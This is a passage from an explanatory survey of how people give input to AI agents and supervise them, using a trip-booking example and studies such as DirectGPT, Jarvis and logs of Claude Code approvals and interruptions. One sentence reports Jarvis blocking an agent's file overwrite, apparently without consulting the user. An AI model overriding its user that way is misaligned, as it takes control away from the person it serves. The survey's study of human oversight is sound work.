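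A system can sometimes delay the point at which an action becomes irreversible. It could keep outgoing emails in an outbox until the traveller has reviewed the finished trip, much as YoloFS holds changes to files. Payments are harder to delay because the fare may rise or someone else may book the last room. A refundable booking gives the traveller more time, usually at a higher price. Where neither a delay nor a refund is possible, the traveller needs an approval gate.

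Going back can even make matters worse by leading the agent to repeat an action. Suppose the traveller restores both the files and the conversation to a point before Pay. The bank has still charged the card, but the agent no longer has any record of the payment, so it might book and pay for the trip again. To prevent this, the system would have to keep a separate list of payments, messages and bookings that restoring doesn't erase, and have the agent check it before continuing.

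## Pointing, drawing, speaking and demonstrating

Users sometimes know what they want before they can describe it. A traveller looking at 20 hotels on a map may see at once which one suits them. Typing "the second one from the river, not the one with nearly the same name by the airport" takes effort, and the agent may still pick the wrong hotel. Pointing and saying "this one" is easier. Input that identifies something by indicating it is called deictic input.

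Pointing identifies an object, while a drawing shows location and shape, such as the part of Lisbon where the traveller wants to stay. Speech is quick and leaves the hands free, so someone can redirect an agent while packing. A demonstration shows how to do something, such as how the traveller files receipts after a trip.

### Joining "this" to a target

*Put-That-There* (Bolt, 1980) describes an early MIT system that combined speech and pointing. The user wore a position sensor on one wrist and sat facing a wall-sized screen, where they created, moved and deleted coloured shapes. A small white cross showed where they were pointing. The speech recogniser knew at most 120 words and accepted up to five in a sentence.

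When the user said "Create a blue square there," the words supplied the colour and the shape, and the size defaulted to medium. The program then waited for a position and read the coordinates of the cross as soon as it recognised "there", so the word worked much like a mouse click. "Put that there" used the same method twice, first to find the object and then its destination. The user did not need to know what the object was called. The selected object's colour briefly faded so that the user could see whether it was the right one.

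Bolt, Schmandt and Hulteen assumed in *Put-that-there* that speech recognition would never be completely accurate, so their system asked the user aloud about ambiguous input.

Timing is harder with a language model, which may take several seconds to respond. By then the user's hand has moved. *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) handles this by keeping a short record of the user's hand movements. The system looks up what the user was pointing at from 1.5 seconds before they began speaking until one second after they finished. It then gives a model the transcript, a list of the objects the user pointed at and for how long, and a description of the scene. If the model reports low confidence in its interpretation, the system asks the user a question.

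On a live website, the page can also change while the traveller is speaking. If the list of hotels re-sorts by price, the same spot on the screen may show a different hotel. The agent would have to save the name of the hotel that was under the pointer when the traveller said "this one". It would need the name anyway to fill in the booking form later.

### Pointing in current assistants

Bolt's system could identify every shape because the user had created it there. On an ordinary screen, a model has to work out what the user is pointing at. In May 2026 Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental mouse pointer that does this, described in *Shaping the future of AI interaction by reimagining the mouse pointer* (Baranes and Marchant, 2026). The pointer gives the Gemini model the text and images around it, so a user can hover over a table and ask for a pie chart, or point at a building and ask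 for directions. In one example, a restaurant in a paused travel video becomes a booking link. Google also began letting people point at part of a web page in Chrome and ask Gemini about it. The post gives demonstrations but no figures for how often the model picks the right target.

Researchers have tried other ways to indicate a target. GazePointAR, which El Alaoui and colleagues cite, uses gaze as well as pointing to work out what a spoken "this" refers to. Plover lets users mark a screenshot to request a repair, and DirectGPT lets them select the part of a result they want to change.

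Pointing, drawing, speaking and demonstrating all leave some doubt about exactly what the user is referring to. A traveller who points at a photo of a hotel room could mean the photo, that type of room or the whole hotel. If the interface highlighted the agent's interpretation before the agent acted, the traveller could catch a wrong guess.

### Showing how something should move

Pointing at a gate and saying "put a door here" does not show how the door should open. Linguists call expressions such as "like this", which draw attention to how someone does something, manner deixis. El Alaoui and colleagues built a system to accept demonstrations of manner in 3D scenes. The user sits at an ordinary display with a hand tracker on the desk.

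The system adds two kinds of input to speech and pointing. The distance between the user's hands can show a size, and a hand movement can show how an object should move. If the user says "open it like this" and sweeps a hand through an arc, the system does the following:

1. It retrieves the recorded path of the user's palm and estimates the plane in which the palm moved.
2. It fits a circle to the path. The centre of the circle suggests where the hinge should go, and a line through the centre at right angles to the plane suggests the hinge's axis.
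3. It works out the hand's angle θ around the centre at each of the *n* recorded moments. From these it calculates the net sweep, θₙ − θ₁, and the total travel, Σ|θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ|.
4. A language model combines these figures with the user's words and the scene, and proposes a mechanism. The user sees a moving, translucent preview and can accept, reject or correct it.

If a hand swings through 75° and stops, its net sweep and total travel are both 75°, which suggests a door that opens once. If the hand swings out and back, the net sweep is close to zero and the total travel is about 150°, which suggests a door that opens and closes. Dividing the total travel by the duration gives the speed, which the system stores separately from the hinge so that the user can later say "slower" without demonstrating the movement again. However, if the hand returns along exactly the same curve, the calculation that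 finds the plane cancels out, and the model has to interpret the path without a fitted circle.

Twelve people used the system to add a door, a flock of birds and a flag to a castle. The researchers showed them animations to reproduce, without describing them in words. Each person did three tasks with each combination of inputs, giving 36 trials per combination. They had about three minutes per task.

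| | Speech only | Speech and pointing | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials finished | 47% | 69% | 89% |
| Average time | 151 s | 133 s | 120 s |
| Average words spoken | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| Physical demand (0 to 100) | 2.9 | 18.8 | 23.3 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant difference in completion was between the full system and speech alone. The study therefore does not establish that demonstration adds anything to pointing. Eight of the 12 participants finished the same number of tasks with the full system as with speech and pointing. The other four all finished more with the full system, but four differing participants were too few for this test to produce a significant result.

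The door task accounted for nine of the 15 additional completions over speech alone. All 12 participants finished it with the full system, but only three did with speech alone. Doors may suit demonstration particularly well, since a hand can imitate a hinge more easily than a flock of birds. Participants also had to copy a movement they had just watched, which favoured input that can imitate movement.

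A trial counted as finished when the participant was satisfied, so completion reflects how much control participants felt they had more than how accurate their results were. The researchers also compared the results with the targets. The full system had the highest match rate on six of eight yes-or-no properties, such as the type of door, and tied for highest on the other two. But none of the 14 accuracy measures differed significantly after correction, nor did time or the number of words.

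Nine participants chose the full system as the version they would keep. But when participants ranked the versions by how well the result matched what they meant, six put speech with pointing first and five put the full system first. Both versions that used the hands were significantly more physically demanding than speech alone.

People mostly demonstrated after the system asked them a question. Only 65 of their 312 turns with the full system included a hand movement, and 42 of those came straight after a question. An agent may have to ask for a demonstration at the right moment, since users may not think to offer one.

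### Drawing on code

*Code Shaping* (Yen, Zhao and Vogel, 2025) let programmers edit code by drawing over it on a tablet. For example, a programmer could draw an arrow from the lines that define some data to a rough bar chart, then a second arrow, labelled "def" (the Python keyword that begins a function), from the chart back to an empty line. The system sent GPT-4o a picture of the marked-up code and the earlier sketches and edits, then updated only the lines the model had changed.

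Eighteen programmers took part, six for each of three versions of the design. The six who used the first version made 74 distinct sketches. Of these, 31 were mainly symbols such as circles and arrows, 23 were mainly code or pseudocode, 11 were mainly ordinary words, and nine were mainly freer drawings such as a line chart. Nearly half were mainly writing. The pen was useful partly because programmers could write an instruction next to the code it applied to.

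Arrows caused particular trouble because the model could not always tell whether they meant "use this code as context" or "change this code". With the second version, 23.2% of sketches needed another attempt because of an interpretation error. Most often, the new code did not do what the programmer intended. The next most common problems were misunderstanding the action the programmer wanted and misreading the marks.

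Programmers usually responded by redrawing, often adding a circle or arrow to show which code they meant. They also had special brushes for adding, deleting, replacing and referring to code, which should have removed much of the ambiguity. Five of the six programmers did not find the brushes particularly useful, and programmers tried them only after redrawing had failed.

The third version began interpreting the marks half a second after the pen stopped, then showed its interpretation and highlighted the code it might change before changing anything. Programmers committed changes 32.4% more often than with the second version, and several said the preview gave them more control. But different people used each version and other features changed too, so the preview may not explain the increase. Programmers also adapted their drawing to the model. One drew squares instead of circles because squares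 worked better, and another stopped crossing out lines with a single stroke because the system sometimes deleted the wrong line.

Yen and colleagues present drawing as an alternative to typing, without arguing that it is better. They did not compare drawing with typed prompts, and the programs were short.

### When a sketch improves the result

*AnnoSketch* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared results with and without a drawing. Sixty people marked up charts to help a reader understand the caption. A Gemini model then produced two annotated versions of each chart, one from the chart and caption alone and one that also used the person's rough sketch. Participants rated both versions from 1 to 7 and chose the more helpful one, without being told which had used their sketch.

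| Chart | Caption | Rating without sketch | Rating with sketch | Chose the version with the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Specific values or comparisons | 5.80 | 5.78 | 40.0% |
| Simple | A broad pattern | 5.63 | 5.53 | 46.7% |
| Complex | Specific values or comparisons | 5.30 | 5.37 | 50.0% |
| Complex | A broad pattern | 4.56 | 5.57 | 65.8% |

The sketch helped only when a complex chart had a caption about a broad pattern. Ratings without a sketch fell as the task became harder, while ratings with one hardly changed, so the sketch seems to have supplied what the model could not infer from the caption. A sketch might help less often with a better model. Some participants may also have recognised their own marks and favoured them, although that would not explain why they showed no such preference for the other charts.

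In 129 of the 169 cases where people preferred the version made without their sketch, the version made with it still reflected what they had drawn. When people preferred the version made with the sketch, the model had usually added something, most often text.

The same may apply to the Lisbon trip. Words are enough if the traveller wants the cheapest hotel with free cancellation. If they want to stay "around the old town but not up the hill", drawing a loop on the map is more useful, because the agent would otherwise have to guess where that area ends.

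Oh and colleagues then collected 1,600 sketches from another 200 people to see what the marks meant. Closed shapes almost always highlighted something (98.2%), although about a quarter also grouped items. Lines were less predictable. A little over half showed a trend or distribution, and others marked a value, joined two items or underlined a label. A system can therefore usually treat a closed shape as a highlight, but may need to ask the user what a line means.

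### Talking to an agent while it works

Speech can give a user access to a run without their having to read the trace. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Just a Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent*, put a second model, called Jarvis, between the user and a working agent. Software turns the user's speech into text and judges whether they have finished talking. Jarvis then answers aloud from the agent's trace. It can also report a problem to the user and pass their advice back to the agent as a short written instruction. It is not allowed to use tools or do the task itself.

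The researchers tested this on 34 tasks, such as arranging a calendar or collecting research papers. Their agent-collaboration test measured whether Jarvis helped the agent succeed. When the agent seemed stuck or was about to do something risky, Jarvis described the problem to an "expert user" and passed on the reply.

| Working agent | Score alone | Score with Jarvis | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
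| GPT-5.4-mini | 44.2% | 49.1% | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5% | 58.5% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.1% | 54.8% | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 18 |

All four agents did better, but the experiment does not show that speech was the reason. The expert user was another language model, and no condition delivered the same help through typed messages. Some of the gain may have come from having a second model watch for mistakes. In one example from the paper, Jarvis blocked the agent from overwriting an existing file, apparently without consulting the user.

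In the user-interaction test, a simulated user with no special expertise asked Jarvis about the agent's progress and the subject of the task, and a model graded the answers from 1 to 5. With GPT-5.4 running Jarvis, 89% of answers about progress and 74% of answers about the subject scored at least 4. With the weakest model, the figures were 70% and 42%. Replies began 0.7 to 2.9 seconds after the question, depending on the model.

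Those grades measure how well an answer agreed with the trace or the request, not whether it would help someone notice a mistake such as the wrong dates. Both tests also paused the agent between actions to make the results repeatable, so, like InterruptBench, they did not cover a user who speaks during an action.

Speech is also a slow way to compare many options. A traveller can scan the prices of six hotels on a screen in a few seconds, but has to remember them if the agent reads them aloud. Spoken commands may therefore work best alongside a display.

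### Teaching a task by recording it

In programming by demonstration, a computer works out a general procedure from an example of someone doing the task. The idea is decades old. El Alaoui and colleagues cite two systems, Peridot and PUMICE. Peridot prompted users to confirm what it had inferred from examples of an interface. PUMICE prompted users to explain concepts that were new to it, and they could answer with a demonstration in an app.

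Teaching by demonstration has reached commercial products through agents that can operate a computer. In June 2026 OpenAI added a recording feature to its Codex agent on Macs. OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay* gives filing an expense report as an example. The user records themselves doing the task, and Codex then writes a skill, a saved set of instructions that the user can inspect and edit and the agent can follow in later runs.

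A traditional macro repeats the same clicks in the same places, so it may fail when a button moves. *Record and Replay* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex instead describes the logic of the task, which should let the agent adapt to a changed page. However, the agent has to infer that logic, often from a single example.

Suppose the traveller records themselves choosing the third hotel in a list. They might have chosen it because it was the cheapest with breakfast, because they had stayed there before, or because it was close to the venue. Each reason implies a different rule for the next trip, but the recorded clicks are the same. A recording also leaves out what the traveller would have done if that hotel had been full.

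Narration can supply some of the missing reasons. Anthropic's version, Teach Claude a skill, has users explain what they are doing as they record, according to Android Authority. Users can also correct the written skill as they would a plan, though they may overlook a plausible but wrong rule, as many people did with the flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment. Trying the skill on a second trip with different dates and hotels would be a better test than reading it, provided the agent stops before it pays.

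### Errors, privacy and access

Richer input gives a system more chances to misread the user. The system can mishear a word, attach it to the wrong object, or mistake an accidental movement for a command. When a programmer in Yen and colleagues' study wrote the letter "x" as part of a sketch, the system took it as the gesture for rejecting an edit. A mistake that is harmless in an editor could cost the traveller money during a booking, for example if the agent misses the "not" in "not this one". Before a payment, the agent should therefore show the hotel, dates and price in writing, even if the traveller chose by pointing or speaking.

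These inputs also expose more information than a typed request. Jarvis listens throughout a run, so its microphone could pick up other people in the room. A screen recording can capture private messages, or the passport number the traveller types into a booking form. Times of AI reports that Codex needs permission to record the screen. Anthropic's feature also asks for access to the mouse and keyboard, according to a training page called *Record a skill*. Controlling when recording starts and stops gives users some protection, but they still have to remember what else is on the screen.

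Whether someone can use an input method depends on their abilities and setting. Speech can help people who find a keyboard difficult, but it may not suit people with speech impairments or anyone in a shared office. Hand tracking and drawing can exclude people with limited hand movement. El Alaoui and colleagues tested their system in a quiet room with people who were comfortable speaking English, and say that users with different motor abilities still need to be studied. Layout also matters. Yen and colleagues moved their preview to the lower right of the screen so that right-handed users could cover it with their hand while drawing, which would not work for left-handed users.

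Availability is another limit. OpenAI did not initially offer its recording feature in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland, and Anthropic offered its own only to Mac users on certain paid plans. More people could use an agent that lets them give the same instruction by typing, pointing or speaking.

### Where text works better

Text is better for exact values and conditions. A hand gesture cannot easily express "no more than €900 in total" or "only if the booking is refundable". Even El Alaoui and colleagues' system instructs its model to prioritize an explicit spoken number over a size shown with the hands. Text can also refer to things that are not on the screen yet, such as hotels the agent hasn't found.

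Small, precise changes can also be quicker to type. Two programmers in Yen and colleagues' study switched to the tablet's keyboard for details because the model took about four to eight seconds to interpret a sketch. Typed instructions also leave a record that the user can search, copy and correct, whereas "put it there" makes little sense later without the accompanying screen.

Combining inputs often works better than replacing text. The traveller could circle part of the map, type "under €160 a night, free cancellation", and then point to one of the hotels the agent finds. Participants in El Alaoui and colleagues' study also combined inputs. Even when they could give demonstrations, they pointed in 81% of their turns, about as often as when they had only speech and pointing.

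## Acting directly on results instead of describing changes

Suppose the Lisbon agent has drafted an itinerary and the traveller wants a different hotel. They could type "use the hotel by the river instead" and hope nothing else changes, or they could drag that hotel from the map onto the itinerary and watch the total drop from €870 to €845. Dragging the hotel is direct manipulation, the style of interface Shneiderman defended against Maes in 1997.

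Shneiderman had coined the term in the early 1980s for systems that shared three principles, which Masson and colleagues summarise:

- The object of interest stays on display, ideally in its final form.
- The user acts on it physically or presses labelled buttons, and does not have to compose complex commands.
- Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible at once.

How direct an interface is depends on how fully it follows these principles. Deleting "Email itinerary" from a plan view is direct manipulation of the plan, because the step disappears at once and the traveller can put it back. But the traveller cares about the trip, which changes only later and only if the agent follows the plan. Rewording a step is even less direct, because it amounts to writing a short prompt.

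A button that sends a hidden prompt is another hard case. A "Find a cheaper hotel" button saves typing and looks like a command in an ordinary program. But if it only passes those words to a model, the result may take several seconds, vary from one press to the next and change the flight as well. Such a button follows the second principle but not the third. It becomes more direct if ordinary software limits what the model can change, shows the change and lets the user undo it.

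*Exploring Mobile Touch Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes its touch interface from DirectGPT, the prototype that Masson and colleagues built, by timing. In DirectGPT, every action ends in a finished prompt, and the user then waits for the result. The touch interface continuously sends the user's finger movements to the model and updates the text as the fingers spread.

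### How DirectGPT turns actions into prompts

DirectGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and edited text, code and simple drawings made of shapes. The user could still type an ordinary prompt, but could also do three other things:

1. Select part of the document. If the user selects "a White Rabbit" in a story and types "add description of its tail", the software sends the model the surrounding passage with a blank where those words were. It asks the model to rewrite only the blank, then puts the reply back into the original text.
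2. Drag objects into the prompt. If the user drags the words "hot" and "suddenly" into a request for synonyms, the software puts numbered marks around both words in the passage and refers to the marks in the prompt. In a drawing, it gives each shape an identifier and uses that.
3. Reuse a command. The software can tell which parts of the prompt are objects, because the user dragged them there. It removes them and adds what remains to a toolbar, as in "draw a black line from ? to ?". The user can then press that button and click two new points.

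Selecting text protects the rest of a passage better than dragging words does, though both look equally direct. When a user selects text, the software inserts only the rewritten part, so the model can't change anything else. Dragging words makes the model rewrite the whole passage, with only an instruction to "keep rest of the text identical" to prevent other changes.

DirectGPT also makes the chosen objects pulse while the model works, so the user can catch a wrong selection. But the pulsing can mislead. If someone types "turn all circles blue except" and drags in a circle, the pulsing circle is the one that should stay the same.

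### The comparison with ChatGPT

Masson and colleagues asked 12 people with experience of programming and ChatGPT to edit text, code and drawings. Each person did 12 tasks with DirectGPT and 12 with a replica of ChatGPT that used the same model.

| | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 56 s | 117 s |
| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
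| Tasks that reached the three-minute limit | 8% | 35% |
| Closeness to the target, rated by participants (1 to 5) | 4.8 | 3.9 |

These results come from a 2023 model. When asked to remove the nose from a smiley face, it often removed the eyes too, and the chat interface gave users no way to prevent that. A current model would make fewer such mistakes, which would probably narrow the gap between DirectGPT and the chat interface. The tasks also favoured DirectGPT, since three in four involved changing particular elements. Participants saw almost no difference in closeness for code, where they could describe a location precisely, such as "the first inner loop".

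Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly with a newer model. Later work has mostly tested other ways of acting on results.

### Prompts as reusable tools

Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, extended the idea of the reusable command. They turned prompts into objects that stay on the screen, and built four kinds for making images:

- Fragments split a prompt into cards, such as "style: illustration". The user can swap a card or drag it onto another picture.
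- Lenses are frames with a prompt attached. Placing one over a drawing of a bird can generate a forest around it.
- Containers show four variations of whatever the user drops into them.
- Brushes pick up a style from one picture and apply it to part of another.

An AI travel agent could similarly let a traveller drag a card reading "quiet street, old building" from a hotel they liked onto the search for their next trip.

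Twelve regular users of generative AI tried ordinary prompting and then each tool, and named one advantage and one drawback of each. All 12 liked choosing which part of an image to change and working from an example. One said a brush could pick up a style "even though I cannot articulate the style well". But another found it "faster to get exactly what I want with prompting", and others complained about the number of actions required or wanted to write a new prompt for major changes. The study measured neither speed nor quality, and participants had to name an advantage for every tool, so the praise is weak evidence of a benefit. It does suggest that such tools help most when people struggle to describe what they want.

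### Accepting, repairing or regenerating

Users can also use direct manipulation to correct work that a model has already started. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) presents a system that animates a sketch from a short description of the movement. The system first proposes which pen strokes belong to each object, such as a bird or a branch, and then proposes a path for each object to follow. It pauses after each proposal so that the user can accept it, repair it by hand or ask for a new one. It produces the animation only after both checks.

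Eight people, mostly university students, each made two animations this way and two by assigning the strokes and drawing the paths themselves. The median time fell from 233 seconds by hand to 72 seconds with the model's proposals, and all eight people were faster with the proposals. They felt about equally in control, with median ratings of 5.5 out of 7 by hand and 6 with proposals.

| Response at the 32 checks | Times | Reasons people gave |
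|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | 27 | The proposal matched what they had imagined, was good enough, or surprised them in a way they liked |
| Repaired by hand | 2 | The error was small and local, and a new proposal might have spoiled the good parts |
| Asked for a new proposal | 3 | The whole movement was wrong, such as going in the wrong direction, which was easier to describe than redraw |

In two of the three cases where people asked for a new proposal, they finished the job by hand. They wanted to describe the overall movement in words and adjust the details directly. AMBIPOM's users divided their edits similarly.

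The time saved shows that a model can do tedious work quickly, but not that the checks helped. Trinh and colleagues acknowledge that testing this would have required a version that produced the animation in one go. They also had no outside judges to rate the animations. People accepted 84% of proposals at once, which could mean that the proposals were good or that people didn't look hard. They had little reason to look hard, because a slightly wrong path for a cartoon bird does no harm.

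### Sliders and forms built for the task

Simpler controls can also replace some typing. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned phrases in a user's prompt into a small form. In "write a funny blog post in 3 paragraphs", "funny" becomes a slider and "3" becomes a counter. Yes-or-no choices become switches, and choices among several options become menus. The slider changes how strongly "funny" affects the probability of each next word as the model writes, rather than adding a hidden prompt.

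Twelve people used the form and an ordinary chat to reproduce a series of target texts, such as the same email in different tones. Raters who did not know which interface had produced each text checked it against four criteria. Texts made with the form met 3.61 of them on average, compared with 3.31 for chat, a small but statistically significant difference. Participants rated their sense of control at 6.3 out of 7 with the form and 4.1 with chat, a much larger gap. The form also included a version history and highlights showing what each control had influenced, so the sliders may not explain all of the improvement. Eight of the 12 preferred typing alone for simple tasks.

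A form like this can offer only what the user or a model thinks to put in it. Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *DimSteer*, instead looked for sliders in the model's own behaviour. Their system has the model answer the same prompt 30 times and records its internal state for each answer, as a long list of numbers. It finds up to three directions in which these states vary most, and a second model names each direction by comparing the texts at its two ends. Moving the sliders then changes the model's internal state *h* to

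*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ Σ *αₖvₖ*,

where *vₖ* is the direction for slider *k*, with a length of 1, and *αₖ* is the slider's position, from −1.5 to 1.5. Multiplying by ‖*h*‖, the size of the current state, keeps the change in proportion. With every slider at zero, the model writes as usual.

Sixteen people revised short texts with the sliders and with typed prompts. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per text with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and rated the mental demand at 2 out of 7 for the sliders and 5 for prompts. They felt equally successful with both, but nobody else rated the texts.

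All 16 participants said the sliders covered things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes. It's hard to know how far to trust the second answer, because one prompt asked for an "urgent" message and one of its sliders was labelled "Urgency". Participants were also lukewarm about whether a slider changed only what its label described. Such side effects would matter more with a travel agent, where a "quieter" slider that also raised the price could put the trip over budget.

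### Questions with a list of options

Many agents ask the user to choose from a short list before they start work, and people readily use these lists. In a study by Kumar and colleagues, participants answered most of the agent's clarifying questions. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), users of a planning assistant asked 1,679 questions and picked 61.7% of them from the assistant's suggestions.

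*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how answering such questions affects people's judgement. Each of 180 participants made three everyday decisions, such as planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions with two options each. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one. In one example, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves and followed the answer, but recommended a lock that would miss the one-week deadline.

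| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also accepted more recommendations, which was partly reasonable because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given, while the other group's followed preferences chosen at random. But acceptance rose almost as much for faulty answers as for correct ones. People were more likely to accept a faulty answer when the error concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it concerned something else (43%).

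The assistant was scripted and the choices were hypothetical, so people might be more careful with an agent that spends real money. Still, the Lisbon traveller could easily make the same mistake. If the agent asks "Near the venue or in the old town?" and then offers a charming hotel in the old town, the traveller may not notice that the total has reached €940. An agent that asks about preferences should also show whether its suggestion meets the fixed requirements.

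### Long, repetitive and conditional work

Direct manipulation suits visible objects and changes that the user makes one at a time. Masson and colleagues concede that typing "all red circles" may be easier than clicking on each one. Conditional instructions are also easier to type than to express by direct manipulation or pointing, because they may concern something that never appears on the screen.

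An interface can offer both direct manipulation and typed requests. In *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?*, Ziegler, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a map editor in which the user could change a map with on-screen controls or by typing a request to GPT-5. Both methods produce the same kind of structured edit, such as setting a layer's colour scheme, and the software restricts the model to such edits. The user can therefore see a typed request take effect in the controls, undo it, or correct part of it by hand.

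Eighteen people, mostly data journalists, tried to reproduce published maps within 30 minutes. All 18 succeeded with the combined editor, in a median of about seven minutes, and with a version that had only the on-screen controls, in about five. Only nine succeeded with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on GPT-5. The comparison was partly between a specialised map editor and a general tool, because Copilot users had to get a whole program working while the editor could produce only valid maps.

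With both methods available, people made 6% of their edits by typing. They mostly typed when clicking would have been tedious. One asked for colour boundaries every ten percentage points instead of setting each by hand, and others asked the model to copy one layer's style to another. In one case, the model missed three settings when copying a style, and the participant fixed them with the controls. Many gave up on typing after an early failure.

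This supports using words for repetition and direct control for corrections. It does not show that adding typed requests improves results, since the combined editor was no faster than the controls alone. The tasks were also short, and nobody had to write a rule for future events.

### From editors to agents

An agent's screen often shows a record of something elsewhere, whereas in a text or map editor the object on the screen is the result. If the traveller drags a hotel off the itinerary after step 7, the hotel still has the booking. An interface that only removed the hotel from the screen would be worse than a typed request, because the traveller would think they had cancelled. It should show the cancellation as pending until the hotel confirms it, along with any fee.

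Before payment, the itinerary is much more like a document, because the traveller can swap hotels freely and the software can update the total at once. But the studies of Cocoa and AMBIPOM did not show that directly editing steps or outputs leads to better results, so the large time savings with DirectGPT and OmniScribble may not carry over to agents.

The shared edits that Ziegler and colleagues used also suggest a way for an agent to track changes the user makes by hand. Whether the user drags a new hotel onto the itinerary or types a request for it, the system could create the same "replace hotel" entry, which the agent would have to read before its next step.

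## How people supervise agents in everyday use

The Lisbon traveller could supervise the booking by approving each action, so that the agent fills in no form and sends no message without permission. Alternatively, the traveller could let the agent run and stay ready to step in. If the traveller walks away from the screen, an agent that needs approval waits, while one that runs freely continues to the payment step.

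People who approve each of an agent's actions need clear permission prompts, while those who step in while it runs need a readable display, a stop button that works at once and a way to undo mistakes. Knowing which style people use helps designers decide which controls to improve. Most of the evidence on this comes from coding agents, which leave detailed logs.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

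Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code. It divided sessions into turns. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

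People who give an agent more freedom also stop it more often. Users who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they turn off the approval prompts, they have to press stop instead. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, or be better at recognising when to step in.

The figures may not show individuals changing with experience. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start. The two rates are also separate averages, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted more.

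Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because it rose smoothly across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase.

The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude classified the reasons in samples of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

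| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
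| To get approval before an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

None of the agent's common reasons for pausing was a scheduled check. Only about a third of users' interruptions supplied context or corrections, so the interruption rate does not measure how many errors users caught.

The logs also do not measure attention. A user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who isn't watching. Fewer interventions can accompany better results. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes.

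More recent figures suggest that many people avoid permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These measures differ from the one in the February study, so they do not show a trend. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, so many new users no longer start by approving routine actions. As a result, the gradual move away from approval that the February study described may disappear.

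### Correcting the agent after it finishes

Interruptions are only a small part of how developers correct agents. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected coding sessions that developers had agreed to publish through a logging tool called Entire. The dataset first appeared in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts. A language model sorted the prompts, apart from interruptions, into four categories:

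- A correction supplies missing information or redirects the agent, for instance by pointing out that it changed the wrong file.
- A rejection refuses or reverses the work without saying what to do instead.
- A failure report says that the result does not work.
- Everything else, such as a new task or an ordinary question, counts as no pushback.

In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back in about 46% of prompts but interrupted only 4.5% of turns, so they corrected the agent roughly ten times as often after it had stopped as while it was working. This makes sense when the median turn lasts about 20 seconds, because developers lose little time by waiting and a finished result is easier to judge. It works less well for the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted at least 55 minutes.

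The pushback rate is approximate. The classifier agreed with human judgement on 79% of test cases when deciding whether a prompt was pushback at all. Corrections also include changes of mind, which are not the agent's fault. For example, a traveller who decides to stay a third night after seeing the flights would count as pushing back.

SWE-chat found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted it. The two studies may have counted different things. Agents in SWE-chat used a dedicated question tool 8,601 times, or about once every 27 prompts, which is close to the 3% rate. If SWE-chat counted only uses of that tool, it missed questions the agent asked in ordinary text.

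Developers often stepped in at the end of planning. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to leave plan mode, although leaving plan mode made up only 0.1% of all its actions. The agent normally waits for approval at that point, so many of these interruptions may be rejections of the plan. Either way, developers redirected the agent before it had changed any code.

Frequent correction does not guarantee a safe result. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers saved to the project. Developers pushed back about as often in these sessions as in others, but a security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when the developer and agent both wrote code. Developers may have delegated different kinds of projects, so this does not show that code was safer because they wrote some of it. But people can object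 only to problems they notice, and a security flaw is much harder to notice than a broken button.

The dataset covers only early adopters working on public projects, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own project. It can also miss sessions where the developer abandoned the agent's work completely, which may include some of the worst failures.

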